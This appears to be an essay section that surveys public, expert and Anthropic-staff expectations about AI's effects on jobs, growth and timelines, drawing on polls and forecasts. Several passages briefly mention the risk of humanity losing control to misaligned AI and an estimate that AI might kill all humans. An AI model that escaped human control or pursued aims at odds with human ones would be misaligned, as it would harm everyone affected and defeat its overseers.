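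There is good reason to expect calm before a sudden change in employment, because workers can do well for as long as AI cannot do one essential part of their job. Handloom weavers did well until power looms arrived, and demand for horses grew for decades before lorries and tractors ended it.

Rapid growth can also start too small to notice. Suppose AI had eliminated 75,000 American jobs, or 0.05% of the total, and the number doubled every six months. After a year it would be 300,000, about as many as employers have recently added in four or five months. After four years it would be 19 million. But losses that levelled off at half a million would look the same for the first year, so nobody could tell from the early figures which path the losses were on.

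So far, employers exposed to AI have mainly stopped hiring beginners. If they began dismissing experienced workers faster than other employers did, while output kept rising, it would suggest that AI had started to replace the judgement that has protected those workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main figures every month, and these more detailed records could show such a change well before the national unemployment rate did.

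## What the public and experts expect

Payroll and price data describe the recent past, while surveys and forecasts concern years that no data cover yet. Surveys and forecasts can show what people believe and fear, and what voters may demand from politicians, but not who will gain or lose, because people can be wrong about their own future. For example, a poll of British handloom weavers in 1805, when their pay was at its peak, would probably have found most of them cheerful.

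### What Americans expect

Most American adults (63%) think AI is advancing too quickly, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted between February 17 and 23. Another 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow. When asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected it to be positive, 40% expected it to be negative, 31% thought the good and bad effects would be equal, and 13% weren't sure.

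People were a little more hopeful about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Some of them apparently think the harm will fall mainly on others. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. The youngest workers have also found fewer openings in occupations exposed to AI, although the survey doesn't show whether that is the reason for their pessimism.

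In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned and 9% more excited, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. Opinion had hardly changed over a year of rapid progress in AI.

None of these questions mentioned superhuman AI, and half of the adults in the February survey didn't use chatbots. Many respondents were probably picturing something close to today's AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect from a singularity.

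In a poll, the research firm Ipsos and the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative asked American workers more directly who would gain. Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder* reports that more than half thought the use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said it would benefit workers and about 14% said it would benefit nobody. About 40% of those earning at least $100,000 a year expected AI to make their jobs better and easier, more than twice the share among those earning under $50,000.

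Anthropic (2026) published a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 48% put curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear, held by 64%, was that AI would cost people their jobs. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* adds that the pollster YouGov did the fieldwork online in November and December 2025, and that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last among the fears, at 27%. Both medical cures and job losses would affect people's everyday lives, and the same person could experience both.

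Public trust in AI companies and the government to manage AI is low. Only 15% in Anthropic's poll trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, and 67% in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Such opinions can affect the outcome as long as politicians need votes, and residents of many places have already organised to stop new data centres.

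### Users in poorer countries

Attitudes outside the United States may be quite different. In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and worries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on their replies, which came from 159 countries and in 70 languages. One Nigerian entrepreneur with no savings hoped that using AI better would help them stop living hand to mouth.

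Claude users in low- and middle-income countries were more optimistic about AI, according to The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*. Users in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as those in Europe and America to say nothing about AI worried them. They also more often saw AI as a way to start a business or get an education where capital and teachers are scarce.

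The interviewees were volunteers who already used Claude, and a version of Claude interviewed them. In India or Nigeria such people are a small and unusual group, probably with better schooling and better phones than their neighbours. The interviews are good evidence that AI's keenest supporters aren't all in rich countries, but we can't learn from them what a farmer without a smartphone expects.

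### Experts on unequal gains

American experts have been more hopeful about AI than the public, especially about its effect on their own lives. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* describes a Pew comparison published in April 2025. More than three-quarters of the experts, who worked on AI or studied it, expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected AI to harm them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs, and 84% of experts and 44% of the public were positive about its effect on medical care.

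Specialists in AI risk worry a good deal about who gets AI's benefits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks they assessed was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance (95% range 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions.

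The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and concentrated power came second, chosen by 23.5%. They rated users and the affected public as most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing capacity as least vulnerable. One participant thought that concentration would be hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits.

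"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, the loss of democracy around the world, or financial damage above $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year and could leave most people unaffected. The risk also combines concentrated power with unshared wealth, although a small group could hold great power and still share the money. The 18% therefore reflects how seriously experts take the subject, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that most people will be left out.

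### Forecasts more than twenty years apart

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April 20 to May 11. The panel's definition of AGI was a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

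Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and then the year they expected this if it happened at all. The median expert said 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 20% by 2039.

Six months later, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They define this as a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a harder standard than beating 90% of professionals,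 yet their date is more than twenty years earlier.

The difference comes partly from the questions and partly from timing. A single occupation that AI couldn't master would delay the panel's AGI, as would a high price or panellists' reluctance to agree that AGI had arrived. The panel also answered before Fable 5, the autumn's mathematical proofs, and METR's November estimate that AI research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before. That estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other single source.

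The panel's short-term forecasts already looked slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters had also underestimated AI in mathematics. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of achieving the gold-medal score it reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

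*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI had solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the forecasters now infer from METR's report. They haven't yet worked out why their model failed.

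Others who follow AI closely are more cautious about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Naam argues that the length of the tasks AI can reliably handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. The panel's dates now look too late, but the 2027 forecast could still be wrong.

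The forecasters with the earliest dates expect a singularity to affect most people, and the harm they fear would reach everyone. Lifland and colleagues want the whole AI industry to pause because they think companies are not on track to make such advanced AI share human aims. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could in effect lose control of its future during 2027.

### Forecasts of how people will live

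Forecasts of median income, poverty or life expectancy would be the most relevant to whether most people's lives change, but researchers more often ask what AI will be able to do or how important it will be overall.

The panel's closest question to this topic used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, so they saw about a one in three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by then. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, superforecasters had raised their estimates more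 than experts had, and the public had barely changed theirs.

The scale measures how much a technology matters to society, not how evenly it spreads. Electricity is rated level 8 even though most American farms went without it for decades.

A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking the right kind of question. Eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters considered hypothetical results in AI research, then predicted how much faster progress would become and how that would affect society. Conditional questions like these separate predictions about the effects of advanced AI from predictions about when it will arrive. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but a larger study could ask the same kind of question about the income of the poorest half of the world.

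### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own employees and the public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 staff with those of 10,980 American adults. According to Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the adults from August 11 to 23 through an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from a routine email to a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it.

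| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
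| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public and Anthropic staff agree about the present but disagree about the next few years. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The percentages exclude the 12% to 21% of the public who answered "don't know", depending on the question. The staff survey didn't offer that option. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

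Anthropic calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting each person's answers into its own economic model. Respondents were not asked to predict growth. An economy growing 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years, and one growing 5.4% a year doubles in about 13. Both rates are more than double last year's 2.2%.

The Chinese news site IT Home, citing Business Insider, reports that most staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most workers in the public survey expected about 8% or lower. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work expected more unemployment. Staff therefore seem to expect very fast economic growth while millions look for work. Most workers would still have jobs at 12% unemployment, but the survey doesn't show what they would earn.

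### Knowledge or interest

Anthropic's employees may be confident because they have seen more. They have larger budgets for AI than most workers and often try models before the public does. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August the agents they directed were working about six times as many hours as the staff, and 19 times as many in research. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold. Someone who had watched that happen in five months could reasonably expect a great deal by 2030, although more code doesn't always mean more finished products.

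Outside investigators have confirmed part of what insiders had been saying. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team found a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, which it had not expected. However, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, and readers would need that analysis to judge whether the speed-up can continue.

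The other reading is that the staff's financial interests shape their beliefs. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that will depend heavily on what investors think AI will do, and many employees stand to gain. TecnoAndroid calls this an obvious conflict of interest. The conflict can matter even if nobody is lying. People who expected little from AI were also unlikely to apply for a job there, and employees spend their days among colleagues who agree with them.

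Some of the staff's predictions, however, make poor advertising, such as high unemployment. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. A company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to choose that message, although a cynic might answer that frightening predictions make a product sound powerful.

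The survey helps somewhat in deciding between the two readings. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the gap, Anthropic's staff should also rate today's AI more highly than the public does, and on the hardest tasks they don't. That isn't conclusive, since staff may have learned how quickly each model improves on the last. Experience with AI does seem to matter. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But enthusiasts may be more likely to become regular users. Even regular users in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do only 40% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

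A better check is whether people with no stake in the company agree. The AI Futures Project's dates are at least as early as the staff's, and it is asking for a pause that would cost AI companies a lot of money. On what AI can do, the events of 2026 have also fit the insiders' forecasts better than the panel's. The insiders' confidence probably comes in good part from knowledge, even if self-interest and self-selection add to it.

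That knowledge is much stronger on what AI can do than on whom it will help. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes there may show what is coming elsewhere. They may well do so for other software firms, but they are a weaker guide to hospitals, building sites and any employer that isn't growing as fast. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 95% of the staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year.
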